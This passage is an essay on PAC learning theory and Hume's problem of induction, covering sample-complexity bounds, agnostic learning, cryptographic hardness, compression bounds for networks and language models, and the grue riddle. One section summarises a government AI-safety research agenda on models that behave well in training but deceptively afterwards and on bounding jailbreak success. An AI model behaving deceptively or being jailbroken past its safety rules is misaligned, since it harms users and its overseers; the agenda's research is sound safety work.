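Together, the lower bounds grow like (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, while the general upper bound for consistent learners has d ln(1/ε) in place of d. For some classes, counting the rules in the class had already closed this gap. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues showed that Valiant's 1984 algorithm for k-CNF formulas and his method for "and" rules both use the smallest possible number of examples, up to a constant factor. They asked whether every class has a learner that avoids the extra ln(1/ε) factor.

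The obstacle was that such a learner has to look outside the class. For some classes and distributions, any learner that returns a rule from the class needs the extra factor of ln(1/ε). Looking outside the class can work, even though the target is inside it, because the learner only needs a small error, and a vote among several slightly wrong rules can achieve that.

Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, finally removed the logarithm, building on a method that Hans Simon had published shortly before. Both methods train many consistent rules on different parts of the data and take a majority vote. Suppose one rule, g, has an error above the desired level, and a second rule, h, is trained on fresh examples that were not used for g. Many of those examples fall in the region where g is wrong. Because h is consistent, it classifies them all correctly, so it is probably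 right about most of that region. The two rules therefore seldom make the same mistake, and a majority vote fails only where many rules are wrong together. Simon used separate data for each rule, which left a very slowly growing extra factor. Hanneke let the training sets overlap in a recursive pattern, so that each rule could be trained on much more of the data.

That pattern requires about m^0.79 training sets, or some 57,000 for a million examples. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, replaced it with bagging, which practitioners had used since the 1990s. In bagging, a learner draws random subsamples from its data, with repetition allowed, trains a rule on each and takes the majority vote. Larsen proved that 18 ln(2m/δ) subsamples are enough, or 344 for a million examples and δ = 0.01.

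Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024) showed in *Majority-of-Three* that the majority vote of three consistent rules has an average error as low as any learner can guarantee, and conjectured that the same is true with high probability. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) proved the conjecture in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* for a learner that splits the sample into three equal blocks and trains one rule on each. If the vote is wrong about a case, at least two of the three rules are wrong about it, so it is enough to bound how often each pair errs together.

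"Optimal" here describes only how the number of examples grows, not the constants. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's theorem bounds the error by 10⁷(d + ln(1/δ))/m. For rectangles at the usual settings, that bound requires 1.7 billion examples, compared with 480 from the strip argument. When d is large, it requires fewer examples than the older general formula only if ε is smaller than about one in 2^1,250,000. Three voters presumably do much better than the proof can show, but a bank that needs a guarantee should still use the older formulas.

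The voting learners also have to find a consistent rule for every subsample, which may be slow. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025) describes another optimal learner with a different computational trade-off.

### When no rule in the class is right

Everything so far assumes that the target lies in the class, which theorists call the realizable case. In agnostic learning, the target may lie outside the class, and the same borrower may even default on one occasion and repay on another. The learner then aims for an error within ε of the best rule's error in the class.

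This increases the number of examples needed. In the realizable case, a single mistake eliminates a rule, so one example is enough to decide between two rules that always disagree. Suppose instead that one such rule is right about 52.5 percent of borrowers and the other is right about 47.5 percent. After m borrowers, the better rule leads by 0.05m on average, but chance shifts that lead by about √m. The average lead and the noise are equal at m = 400, which is 1/ε² for ε = 0.05, so the bank needs considerably more than 400 records to tell which rule is better.

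For a finite class we can repeat the earlier calculation. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, limits the chance that a rule's error rate on the sample is off by more than ε/2 to 2e^(−ε²m/2). Adding this over all rules and setting the total to δ gives

m = (2/ε²) ln(2|H|/δ).

With that many records, the rule with the fewest mistakes on the sample is within ε of the best. For the bank's list of 2²⁰ rules, the formula gives about 15,300 examples, compared with 370 in the realizable case. Halving ε now quadruples the number required.

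Agnostic learning of a class of VC dimension d requires (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples, up to a constant factor, and a learner that picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on its examples achieves this bound. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) extends the bound to rules that leave some cases undefined, such as a credit-scoring rule that doesn't classify applicants near its threshold. Picking the rule with the fewest mistakes can fail for these classes, so Zou constructs a different learner.

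The jump from 1/ε to 1/ε² is less abrupt than it looks. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, treated the error of the best rule, here called L*, as a quantity in its own right. Once L* enters the formula, picking the rule with the fewest mistakes is no longer optimal, and neither is any other method that stays within the class. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, then gave a learner whose sample size matches the lower bound at every L*. Up to a constant (again a huge one) it needs

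(L*/ε² + 1/ε)(d + ln(1/δ))

examples. If L* is zero, this is the realizable rate, and the 1/ε² term takes over only when L* is larger than ε. A class that is nearly right therefore costs little more than one that is exactly right, unless the bank wants to come much closer to the best rule than that rule comes to the truth.

Noisy labels are only part of the reason agnostic learning needs more examples. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, consider targets that give every case a fixed label but lie outside the class. The number of examples needed then depends on the diameter K, the largest number of cases on which two rules in the class disagree. If K is infinite, the number still grows like 1/ε². The labels of many rare cases can lean slightly towards one rule, as if a biased coin had set them, and a learner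 that rarely sees the same case twice cannot distinguish this from noise. If K is finite, a learner can memorise the labels it has seen and use its best rule elsewhere, which reduces the number to roughly K^(1/3)/ε for a fixed VC dimension and δ.

Agnostic learning's guarantee holds for any target, but only relative to the best rule in the class. If the target is an arbitrary labelling of the 2³⁰ kinds of borrower, the best "and" rule will typically be wrong about nearly half of them, and coming within 5 percentage points of that is no better than flipping a coin. The lower bounds for arbitrary rules still hold, and the failure to learn such a target shows up as a large L*.

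### Enough data, too little time

A class can have a small VC dimension and still be impossible to learn in practice, because nobody can find a good rule in it. For example, there are fewer than 2^7000 formulas of at most 1,000 symbols that combine 100 yes-or-no properties using "and", "or" and "not" in any arrangement. About 97,000 examples are therefore enough for any learner that returns a formula consistent with them, but the sample-size calculation doesn't show how to find such a formula.

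Valiant saw in 1984 that if secure encryption exists, some functions that are easy to compute are infeasible to learn, even for a learner that chooses its own examples. An encryption function is easy to compute for anyone who has the key. If it is secure, an eavesdropper without the key cannot work out the function, or even an approximation to it, in any reasonable time, even after picking messages and seeing their encrypted forms. A learner that chooses its own examples is in the same position as this eavesdropper.

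Michael Kearns and Valiant made this concrete in 1989 for classes that people had hoped to learn, including Boolean formulas and finite automata (simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time). One version of the argument uses RSA, an encryption scheme in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Anyone can therefore make labelled examples by encrypting random messages and labelling each encrypted text with the last bit of its message. A formula of manageable size, with the secret key built in, can compute that bit from the encrypted text and some of its powers. A learner for such formulas could approximate this one from the examples alone and use the approximation to recover the last bit of new messages, which is enough to break RSA.

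The result holds whatever form the learner's answer takes, and even if the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing. It depends on the unproven assumption that problems such as breaking RSA have no efficient solution. The lower bounds on the number of examples don't depend on any such assumption.

Sometimes learning is hard only because of the form the answer must take. Leonard Pitt and Valiant studied formulas with at most k alternatives joined by "or", where each alternative is an "and" rule of any length (k-term DNF). They found, as Ehrenfeucht and colleagues report, that learning such formulas is NP-hard if the learner must answer with a formula of the same kind. But any such formula can also be written as a k-CNF formula. With k = 2, for instance, "(a and b) or (c and d)" is equivalent to "(a or c) and (a or d) and (b or c) and (b or d)". Valiant's deletion algorithm learns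 k-CNF formulas quickly, so a learner that may answer in this richer form avoids the hard search.

The efficient method needs more examples because the richer class is much larger. With 100 properties and two alternatives, the counting formula gives about 4,500 examples for the original class and about 279,000 for the richer one. With n properties and k alternatives, the efficient method needs on the order of n^(k−1) times as many examples as the lower bound. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues left open whether an efficient learner could succeed with fewer.

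## Explaining success with fewer examples than the worst case requires

With 30 yes-or-no attributes and an unrestricted class, the bank needs at least 671 million records to guarantee a rule with 5 percent error. Suppose default really depends on a single attribute, such as a missed payment. A learner could start with the 60 rules that use one attribute (30 attributes, each read either way). By the counting formula, 174 records are enough to rule out every bad one with 99 percent confidence. If one of the 60 fits all the records, the bank can rely on it, even though the learner would have gone on to far more complicated rules if none had fit.

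This doesn't contradict the lower bound, which concerns the worst target and distribution. A learner that tries simple rules first still needs hundreds of millions of records for most targets. Theorists describe easier problems by letting the guarantee vary with the target, the distribution or the rule the learner finds.

### Sample sizes that depend on the target

Suppose borrowers default exactly when the size of the loan falls within certain ranges. The class of all finite unions of intervals has infinite VC dimension, like the unions of rectangles described earlier, but Blumer and colleagues give a practical learner for it. The learner sorts the examples by loan size, which produces alternating runs of defaults and repayments, and draws the tightest interval around each run of defaults. Two runs of defaults with a repayment between them must belong to different ranges, so the learner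 never draws more intervals than there are ranges in the target.

Unions of at most s intervals have a VC dimension of 2s, by the same argument that showed single intervals have a VC dimension of 2. With d = 2s and the usual ε and δ, the general formula gives 2,568 examples for one interval and 12,836 for five.

Gyora Benedek and Alon Itai studied this kind of guarantee, nonuniform learning, in which the sample size may depend on the target but must work for every distribution. They proved that a class is learnable in this sense exactly when it is a union of classes H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on, each with finite VC dimension.

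If the number of intervals s has no limit, the bank can't fix a sample size beforehand, but it can check afterwards whether it has enough records. It divides the total failure probability δ among the possible values of s, assigning δ/2 to rules with one interval, δ/6 to rules with two, and δ/(s(s + 1)) to rules with s. These shares add up to δ, so the bounds for every s hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. If the learner fits 12,836 records with five intervals, the bank can conclude that the error is at most 5 percent, even though it didn't know the number of intervals in advance.

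Vapnik's structural risk minimisation extends this idea to rules that make some mistakes on the sample. It chooses the rule with the smallest sum of sample error and a penalty that is larger for rules from more flexible classes (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*).

### Learning rates that depend on the distribution

If the distribution also stays fixed, and the rare borrower from the previous section has probability p, a sample of n records misses this kind of borrower with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A learner that then guesses wrong has error p, so its average error is p(1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.05, this is about 0.03 percent after 100 records and practically zero after 1,000.

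A PAC bound has to cover every p, including the worst one for each sample size n. That p is 1/(n + 1), which gives an average error of about 0.37 percent at 100 records and 0.037 percent at 1,000. For any fixed p, the error falls exponentially as n grows, while the worst case over all p falls only in proportion to 1/n. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Theory of Universal Learning* that real learning resembles the fixed-p case, because the source of the data usually stays the same while the learner collects more.

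"A Theory of Universal Learning" lets the constants in the learning rate depend on the distribution. It proves that every class with at least three rules has one of exactly three optimal rates, assuming the target lies in the class.

1. Exponential: the average error falls like e^(−n). Every finite class has this rate. So does the class of rules "default after t or more late payments", where t is a whole number.

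2. Linear: the average error falls like 1/n. An example is a threshold on a continuous scale, such as the ratio of debt to income, where the learner can keep narrowing the gap around the threshold but never closes it.

3. Arbitrarily slow: the error still goes to zero for every distribution, but for any rate fixed in advance, however slow, some distribution makes the learner slower. The class of all possible rules over an infinite set of cases behaves this way.

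A game determines which rate a class has. In each round, an opponent shows a case and the learner labels it. The learner wins once no rule in the class fits all the labels so far. If the learner can force a win, the rate is exponential. With late payments, the learner labels the first case, say 7, "default", which leaves only the thresholds up to 7, and then eliminates these one by one. On a continuous scale, the opponent can keep the game going forever by choosing another point between the remaining thresholds. To separate linear from arbitrarily slow classes, Bousquet and colleagues use a version in which the opponent shows one case in the first round, two in the second, and so on. If the learner can force a win only in this version, the rate is linear.

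These rates don't correspond to VC dimension. Suppose town number k has k kinds of borrower, and all defaulters live in one unknown town, where any combination of kinds may default. The class shatters every town, so its VC dimension is infinite, yet its rate is exponential. A learner can achieve this rate by predicting repayment for everyone until it sees a defaulter, which reveals the town and leaves only finitely many possible rules. A consistent learner with a poor way of choosing among rules could do much worse. For a similar class, Bousquet and colleagues construct one that learns arbitrarily slowly.

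The same three rates occur with more than two labels, as long as the number of labels is bounded, according to *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022). *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) extends the approach to targets outside the class.

This relaxation gives up what made PAC learning useful, a sample size that can be calculated in advance. Suppose every wrong rule in the bank's list of 2²⁰ rules errs on at least 20 percent of borrowers. Then 83 records are enough to find a rule with no error, with 99 percent confidence. If some wrong rule errs on only one borrower in a thousand, the same calculation gives about 18,500 records. The bank doesn't know which situation it is in, so it can't use an exponential rate to decide how many records to collect.

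### Bounds that depend on the rule found

Another approach keeps the guarantee for every target and distribution but gives a different bound for each rule. Before seeing the data, the learner assigns every rule h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, one rule's true error exceeds its sample error by more than t with probability at most e^(−2mt²). Allowing each rule a share P(h)δ of the failure probability and solving for t gives a bound that holds for all rules at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

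error(h) ≤ sample error(h) + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)].

A compression bound sets P(h) = 2^(−b), where b is the number of bits needed to describe h in a code fixed before seeing the examples, so ln(1/P(h)) is b ln 2. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the error of a 500-bit rule is at most 13 percentage points above its sample error, and the error of a 5,000-bit rule is at most 42 points above.

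PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a learner that chooses a distribution Q over rules and draws one at random for each prediction. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q departs from P, replaces ln(1/P(h)) in the formula, and the usual version adds a small term that grows with ln m. If P gives equal weight to a million rules, choosing one of them contributes ln 1,000,000, or 13.8. Spreading Q evenly over a thousand good rules contributes only 6.9, so a learner gets a better bound when it doesn't have to commit to a single rule.

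The weights P can express any prior expectation, and a good choice can make the margin much smaller. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) applies this to prompts, the written instructions given to a language model. Suppose someone tests prompts of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, on 1,000 examples. If P treats all such prompts equally, the formula's margin is 74 points. But most of these prompts are gibberish, and if P comes from a language model that gives each token of the chosen prompt a probability of about 1 in 20, the margin falls to 39 points.

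### Networks that can fit random labels

A neural network passes its input through layers of units, and training adjusts the weights on the connections between them. The functions that an architecture can compute, across all settings of its weights, form a hypothesis class. Peter Bartlett, Nick Harvey and colleagues determined almost exactly the largest possible VC dimension for networks built from a common type of unit, which outputs zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it. With W weights and L layers, the VC dimension is at most a constant times W L log W, and some networks reach a constant times W L log(W/L).

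Modern networks often have far more weights than training examples, so these results seem to imply that they will fail. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) illustrated the problem in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained several networks on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, then trained the same networks again with every label replaced by a random one. The table shows the results without the usual techniques for reducing overfitting.

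| Network | Weights | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Alexnet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only slightly longer than with the true labels. On new images they were correct about 10 percent of the time, the same as guessing. When Zhang and colleagues increased the share of random labels gradually, the networks still fitted the training set every time, but their error on new images rose steadily towards 90 percent. On ImageNet, a larger collection, a network reached 95.20 percent training accuracy on about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

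They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of any n points with d coordinates. For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, 103,072 weights are enough.

The best version of Inception had an error of 10.7 percent on the true labels after training on 50,000 images. If its VC dimension is roughly its number of weights, the shattering argument requires about 1.26 million examples to guarantee 11 percent error. This comparison is rough because VC dimension applies to two labels and CIFAR10 has ten. The two results are compatible because the shattering argument averages over all labellings, most of which look random. Inception did fail on random labels, and its low error was on the labels that people give to photographs.

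VC dimension cannot explain the success, because the class was the same whether the network was trained on true labels or random ones. Bounds that depend on the learned rule can at least distinguish the two cases. After training on random labels, Inception had no errors on the 50,000 training images and about 90 percent error on new ones. For the compression formula to hold, any code fixed in advance must use at least 117,000 bits to describe that rule. The rule learned from true labels had about 14 percent error on new images, and its minimum is only about 2,900 bits.

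Sterkenburg and colleagues object that explaining networks' generalisation by saying that training prefers simple rules relies on the authority of the classical theory. The classical theorems connect generalisation to the simplicity of a class of rules, whereas the newer explanations treat an individual rule as simple because it has, for example, small weights or a short description, without a theorem that connects these properties to low error. A compression bound does connect a short description to low error, but only for a code chosen before the data. It doesn't explain why training on real photographs should find rules that are short in a reasonable code.

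### Bounds for language models

For years such bounds were vacuous for neural networks, meaning they guaranteed nothing better than guessing. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained a non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound in 2017 for a small randomised network that reads handwritten digits. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues did the same for large language models in 2024, including the LLaMA2 family. But *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the LLaMA2 bound applies to a version compressed to 2 bits per weight and may not hold for the original model.

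A generalization bound can be non-vacuous and still very loose. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds a model's next-token prediction loss in bits, using the number of active features instead of the number of weights. For GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, the measured loss is 7.37 bits, the bound is 14.84, and uniform guessing gives 15.62, so the bound covers about a tenth of the distance from guessing to the measured loss. For Gemma-2B, the measured loss is 6.43 bits, the bound is 13.60, and guessing gives 17.97, so the bound covers 38 percent of the distance.

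Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, came much closer to the measured performance by bounding only the last stage of training. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights, on tasks whose answers a program can check. Because the starting model is fixed, the compression formula counts only the bits that describe the change to it.

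To make that change small, they first trained a teacher model without tight limits, then trained a student model to imitate it using very few adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. The formula doesn't restrict how the learner finds its rule, so the teacher's size doesn't count. The student kept 84 to 97 percent of the teacher's accuracy. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the accuracy guaranteed with 95 percent confidence was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's.

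In three of the four areas, the part of the margin that depends on description length was 7 to 8 points. With about 450,000 training questions, this corresponds to a change of roughly 7,000 to 8,000 bits, or about a kilobyte. The fourth area, database queries, had 2.5 million questions and a smaller margin.

The guarantee covers the student but not the teacher, and applies only to new questions drawn from the same distribution as the training questions. It also requires that the starting model be independent of the training questions. Zhu and colleagues took these questions from published collections, so some may have been in the model's earlier training data. They have not shown that models hundreds of times larger would still perform well after the same compression.

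A fresh test set is usually better than a compression bound for certifying a finished model. If nobody used the test questions to choose the model, the margin doesn't depend on description length, and 4,096 questions give a margin of 1.9 percentage points at 95 percent confidence for both the teacher and the student. Compression bounds are more interesting as explanations, because they show that a kilobyte of changes can account for most of the improvement, and a change that small could hardly have memorised the training questions.

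### What the AI Security Institute asks of learning theory

*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is about using learning theory to help make AI systems safe. It starts from the observation that infinitely many functions fit the training data but differ elsewhere. Which one a model learns depends on its inductive bias, and a model with the wrong bias could behave well in training and harmfully afterwards. The institute therefore asks which architectures and training methods favour helpful behaviour over deceptive behaviour, and whether theory could predict failures that researchers now explain only after they happen.

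AISI also seeks guarantees. One proposed problem is whether, when a model checks its own output, a PAC-Bayes or compression bound can limit the remaining probability of a successful jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to ignore its safety rules. Such a bound would average over some distribution of prompts, but an attacker deliberately looks for the rare prompts that work. AISI acknowledges that average-case arguments offer little assurance when an attacker can force a system into rare, unsafe states. Even without an attacker, an error rate of ε may be too high if a single mistake could cause large-scale harm.

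Other questions in the agenda are about learning what people value. Suppose the true reward function depends on facts that the system never observes directly, such as whether someone is suffering. AISI asks under what conditions the available data would identify that function, and how many examples it would then take to learn it to a given accuracy. If the data can't identify it, AISI asks whether a system could at least learn upper and lower limits on the reward tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions.

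## Judging whether the guarantee answers Hume

The sample sizes in the preceding sections follow by proof from a few premises. If PAC learning fails to answer Hume, then either he would have rejected one of those premises, or the argument proves a different conclusion from the one he thought nobody could justify.

### The case in favour

Hume's argument leaves no grounds, even probabilistic ones, for expecting the next raven to be black. Aaronson replies that the finite-class theorem describes a non-trivial range of situations in which induction must succeed with high probability. The range is limited to hypothesis classes of finite VC dimension, because a learner whose class has infinite VC dimension is in the position Hume described. Aaronson doesn't claim that this dissolves the problem, but he sees one advantage of PAC learning over Bayesian accounts of induction, which need a numerical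 probability for every hypothesis before any evidence comes in. A PAC learner only has to decide which hypotheses to consider, but it needs an assumption about how observations arise, which the Bayesian can do without.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni defended a more modest claim in their book *Reliable Reasoning* (2007). As Zhao explains in *A statistical learning approach to a problem of induction* (2018), they treat induction as a practical question of telling reliable methods from unreliable ones. The method they consider is choosing the rule that fits the sample best. By the VC theorem, this method is reliable exactly when the class of rules has finite VC dimension.

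Tom Sterkenburg points out in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* that reliability in this sense is a property of the method, not of the particular rule it selects. But Hume's reasoner has already seen the 500 ravens and wants to know about the next one.

Valiant addresses the question himself in his 2013 book *Probably Approximately Correct*, naming two assumptions that induction needs. The invariance assumption is that the learner applies a generalisation in a context not fundamentally different from the one in which it was learned. The learnable regularity assumption is that the world contains regularities that a learner can detect with a feasible amount of data and computation. As the encryption example showed, the existence of patterns is not enough to satisfy this assumption.

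### Whether future cases come from the same source

The invariance assumption looks very much like the principle that Hume thought nobody could support. The PAC theorem is a demonstrative argument, and Hume accepted using such arguments to derive one claim about the world from another. If all ravens, past and future, are random draws from one population, then 500 black birds in a row would be very unlikely unless other colours were rare. Hume's question is what justifies assuming that they are all drawn from one population, since we can suppose without contradiction that the population changes tomorrow. The bank may reply that each year's borrowers have so far resembled the previous year's, but concluding that next year's will too is the kind of induction Hume questioned.

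This premise is weaker than the principle that nature is uniform, since the distribution can be anything and the bank needs it to stay fixed only for its own borrowers. But it is still demanding. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the standard guarantees require independent draws from one distribution, and that theorists can't extend them much beyond stationary sources, in which successive cases may depend on each other but the overall statistics don't change.

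The bank can test its other premise, that its class contains a good rule. By the earlier agnostic calculation, about 15,300 records are enough to bring the sample error of every one of the 2²⁰ rules in the class within 2.5 percentage points of its true error, with 99 percent confidence. If the class contains no good rule, every rule in it will do badly on the records. This test assumes that the records and the future borrowers come from the same source, and the bank can't learn from old records, however many it has, that the source is about to change. So the part of Hume's doubt that PAC learning leaves unanswered is mostly about this invariance assumption.

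Aaronson calls this assumption the theorem's most serious drawback, but for a different reason than Hume's. PAC learning describes an undergraduate who prepares for an exam by solving last year's problems, or an employer who uses past hires to predict which applicants will do well, but not Einstein, who made predictions about phenomena different in kind from anything yet observed. Following the physicist David Deutsch, Aaronson says science looks for explanations that also cover hypothetical situations, such as the sun suddenly disappearing. He considers finding a mathematical model of that kind of learning an outstanding open problem.

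### Green and grue

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the "new riddle of induction". In Aaronson's version, "grue" means green before 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green", and the riddle is why we should expect emeralds to be green in 2031.

In PAC terms, each case in the riddle is an emerald together with the date on which someone examines it. Both rules classify every example correctly. They disagree only about dates after 2029, which have probability zero under the distribution that produced the examples, so both have zero error under that distribution. A learner that returned "grue" would therefore satisfy the PAC guarantee. If one example in twenty came from after 2029, 90 examples would be enough to eliminate the wrong rule with 99 percent confidence. Goodman's riddle is thus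 a case where the invariance assumption fails, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either rule.

Goodman argued against preferring "green" because it is simpler, since simplicity depends on vocabulary. Suppose a language has no words for green and blue but has "grue" and "bleen" (blue before 2030 and green afterwards). Its speakers would have to describe green emeralds as "grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards", so to them "green" would be the more complicated hypothesis.

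Aaronson responds that vocabulary matters less as learning problems grow. He compares the grue language to a programming language that has no multiplication but has the function 17x − y − x² + 2xy. A programmer using it would define multiplication once and never use the odd function again. Similarly, a grue speaker can define "green" once, so translating a hypothesis between the two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits. If the definition takes 100 bits, the formula for short rules requires about 1,400 more examples at the usual ε and δ. For a 500-bit rule, the requirement rises from about 7,000 to 8,400, but for a 50,000-bit rule it rises from about 693,000 to 695,000, or 0.2 percent. Aaronson calls grue a "small-n effect", where n is the size of the problem.

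There is an exception when one language can express things the other can't. For instance, if only one allows expressions nested to any depth, some hypotheses may be exponentially longer in the other. Newton's mechanics might look as unwieldy as Ptolemy's epicycles to someone who had never heard of differential equations, because they could use it only through a huge table of precomputed solutions.

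Aaronson concedes that vocabulary could still matter for predicting the colour of emeralds, because the hypothesis is only a few words long. His argument supports using description length in large problems, but it doesn't solve the "grue" riddle. He thinks the question of why "grue" fits the world poorly is more about the world than about language.

The VC dimension avoids the vocabulary problem because it is a property of a whole class of rules and doesn't depend on how anyone describes each rule. Switching from "green" to "grue" reverses every rule's label on cases after 2029. A class that shatters a set of cases still shatters it after the switch, so its VC dimension is the same in both languages. As Sterkenburg notes, language matters again only when someone redescribes the cases themselves.

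The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another answer, from the tradition of Putnam and Gold. Suppose either all emeralds are green, or all are grue with some unknown changeover date. One method predicts green until a blue emerald appears and then adopts the grue hypothesis with that date. It settles on the truth in every case. A method that always expects the change to come next never settles on the truth if all emeralds are green. Speakers of either language would agree on this comparison. The comparison depends on the list of possibilities, though, and other lists favour projecting grue. This answer also gives no limit on how long the learner may take to reach the truth.

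### Justifying an algorithm relative to a class

One objection to the guarantee is that it is worthless until someone justifies the hypothesis class, since any class favours some rules over others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald respond by separating the class from the algorithm. The no-free-lunch theorems apply to functions that take only data as input, whereas many standard algorithms also take a hypothesis class. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, picks the rule in a given class that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. If the class is fixed, the algorithm must fail in some situations where a different class would have succeeded. But the same algorithm could have used that other class, so its failure is not a reason to prefer a different algorithm.

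Their test case compares minimising training error with maximising it. If the class contains |H| rules and there are n examples, the expected error of the minimising algorithm exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most

√(ln|H| / (2n)).

This holds for every distribution. Reversing the proof shows that picking the rule with the most mistakes on the sample gets equally close to the worst rule in the class. For the bank's list of 2²⁰ rules and 10,000 records, the margin is 2.6 percentage points. If the best rule errs on 10 percent of borrowers and the worst on 90 percent, minimising gives an expected error of at most 12.6 percent, and maximising gives at least 87.4 percent. Minimising is therefore the better way to use the class, even if nobody has shown that the class is good.

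But according to the no-free-lunch theorems, both algorithms have an error of 1/2 when averaged uniformly over all possible situations. Both results are true. Since one algorithm always picks a rule close to the best and the other a rule close to the worst, their average errors can be equal only if the best and worst rules are almost equally good on average. With 10,000 records, the best rule on the bank's list has an average error of at least about 47.4 percent, which is little better than guessing, and the worst has an average error of at most about 52.6 percent.

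Cross-validation can be defended against anti-cross-validation in a similar way. If the bank holds back half of its n records to choose among k methods trained on the other half, the chosen method's expected error is at most √(ln k / n) above the best method's. For 100 methods and 10,000 records, that bound is 2.1 percentage points. Anti-cross-validation tends to select the worst method instead.

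One might object that minimising training error has a bias of its own, since it assumes that the evidence so far isn't misleading. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this, but reply that the assumption is already part of the learning problem because it follows from independent draws from one distribution. So the algorithm's justification is relative to both a class and the invariance assumption.

They connect this with a criticism of Hume by the philosopher Elliott Sober. Sober thinks Hume confused the claim that every induction needs some assumption with the claim that one assumption, such as the uniformity of nature, underlies them all. The first doesn't imply the second, just as every train having a driver doesn't imply that one person drives all the trains. The bank assumes something about borrowers and the ornithologist something about ravens, and neither needs a view about nature in general.

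This removes the circle in Hume's argument, but it leaves a regress. The bank's assumption about borrowers presumably rests on earlier experience, and learning from that experience required other assumptions. The philosopher Samir Okasha finds a regress less troubling than basing all inductive reasoning on one enormous, untestable assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think that settles the matter. They conclude that no class has an absolute justification, and that a few steps back the regress leaves machine learning and becomes the ordinary problem of induction.

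Sterkenburg argues that justification relative to a class is still worth having. He draws on a pragmatist tradition that goes back to Charles Peirce, who held that writing down a question about a belief doesn't create a real doubt. Inquirers always start with beliefs they don't doubt, and they need a good way to improve on them. A theorem showing which algorithm makes the best use of a given class helps with that. This seems right about what the bank can get from the theory, but Sterkenburg sets Hume's question aside rather than answering it.

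Separating the algorithm from the hypothesis class also works less well for neural networks, which can fit even random labels. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that much of the bias then comes from the training procedure, so the algorithm and its bias can't be sharply separated. Engineers also tend to choose network designs by trial and error, without first writing down what they know about the problem.

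### A reason to prefer simple classes

An absolute justification for choosing a class may not exist, and the computer scientist Pedro Domingos argued in the 1990s that there can't be a general reason to choose a simple class either, because for every domain where the simpler rule predicts better, there is another where the more complex rule does. PAC theorems help only if the learner happens to choose a small class that contains a good rule, and they don't provide a way to find such a class.

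Sterkenburg accepts all this and defends a narrower argument, which treats simplicity as a means to an end. Suppose someone wants a method with a PAC guarantee relative to what they already know. To get one, they must express their knowledge as a class with finite VC dimension, and a smaller dimension gives a stronger guarantee. So they have a reason to make the class as simple as their knowledge allows. The argument doesn't assume the world is simple, and it gives no reason to prefer the shorter of two rules in the same class.

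The qualification about prior knowledge is essential, because without it the best choice would be a class with a single rule, which has VC dimension 0 and leaves the learner nothing to learn. The error of the chosen rule is the error of the best rule in the class plus the extra error from failing to find that best rule. A simpler class reduces the extra error, but its best rule may be less accurate.

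For example, suppose the best of the bank's 2²⁰ rules errs on 8 percent of borrowers, and a richer class of 2²⁰⁰ rules contains one that errs on only 1 percent. By the formula above, with 1,000 records the smaller class guarantees an expected error of at most about 16 percent, and the richer class about 27 percent. With 10,000 records, the guarantees are 10.6 and 9.3 percent, so the richer class is better. The bank doesn't know the 8 and 1 percent figures in advance, so it has to choose a class using what it knows about borrowers. If it knows too little, it can use structural risk minimisation to compare several classes by their sample errors, but it still has to choose which classes to compare.

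### Counting only unseen cases

Wolpert thought learning theory reached positive results partly by measuring the wrong kind of error. The usual measure covers all new draws, including cases identical to ones in the sample. He wanted to count only cases the learner hasn't seen, since a learner can get the others right by memorising them.

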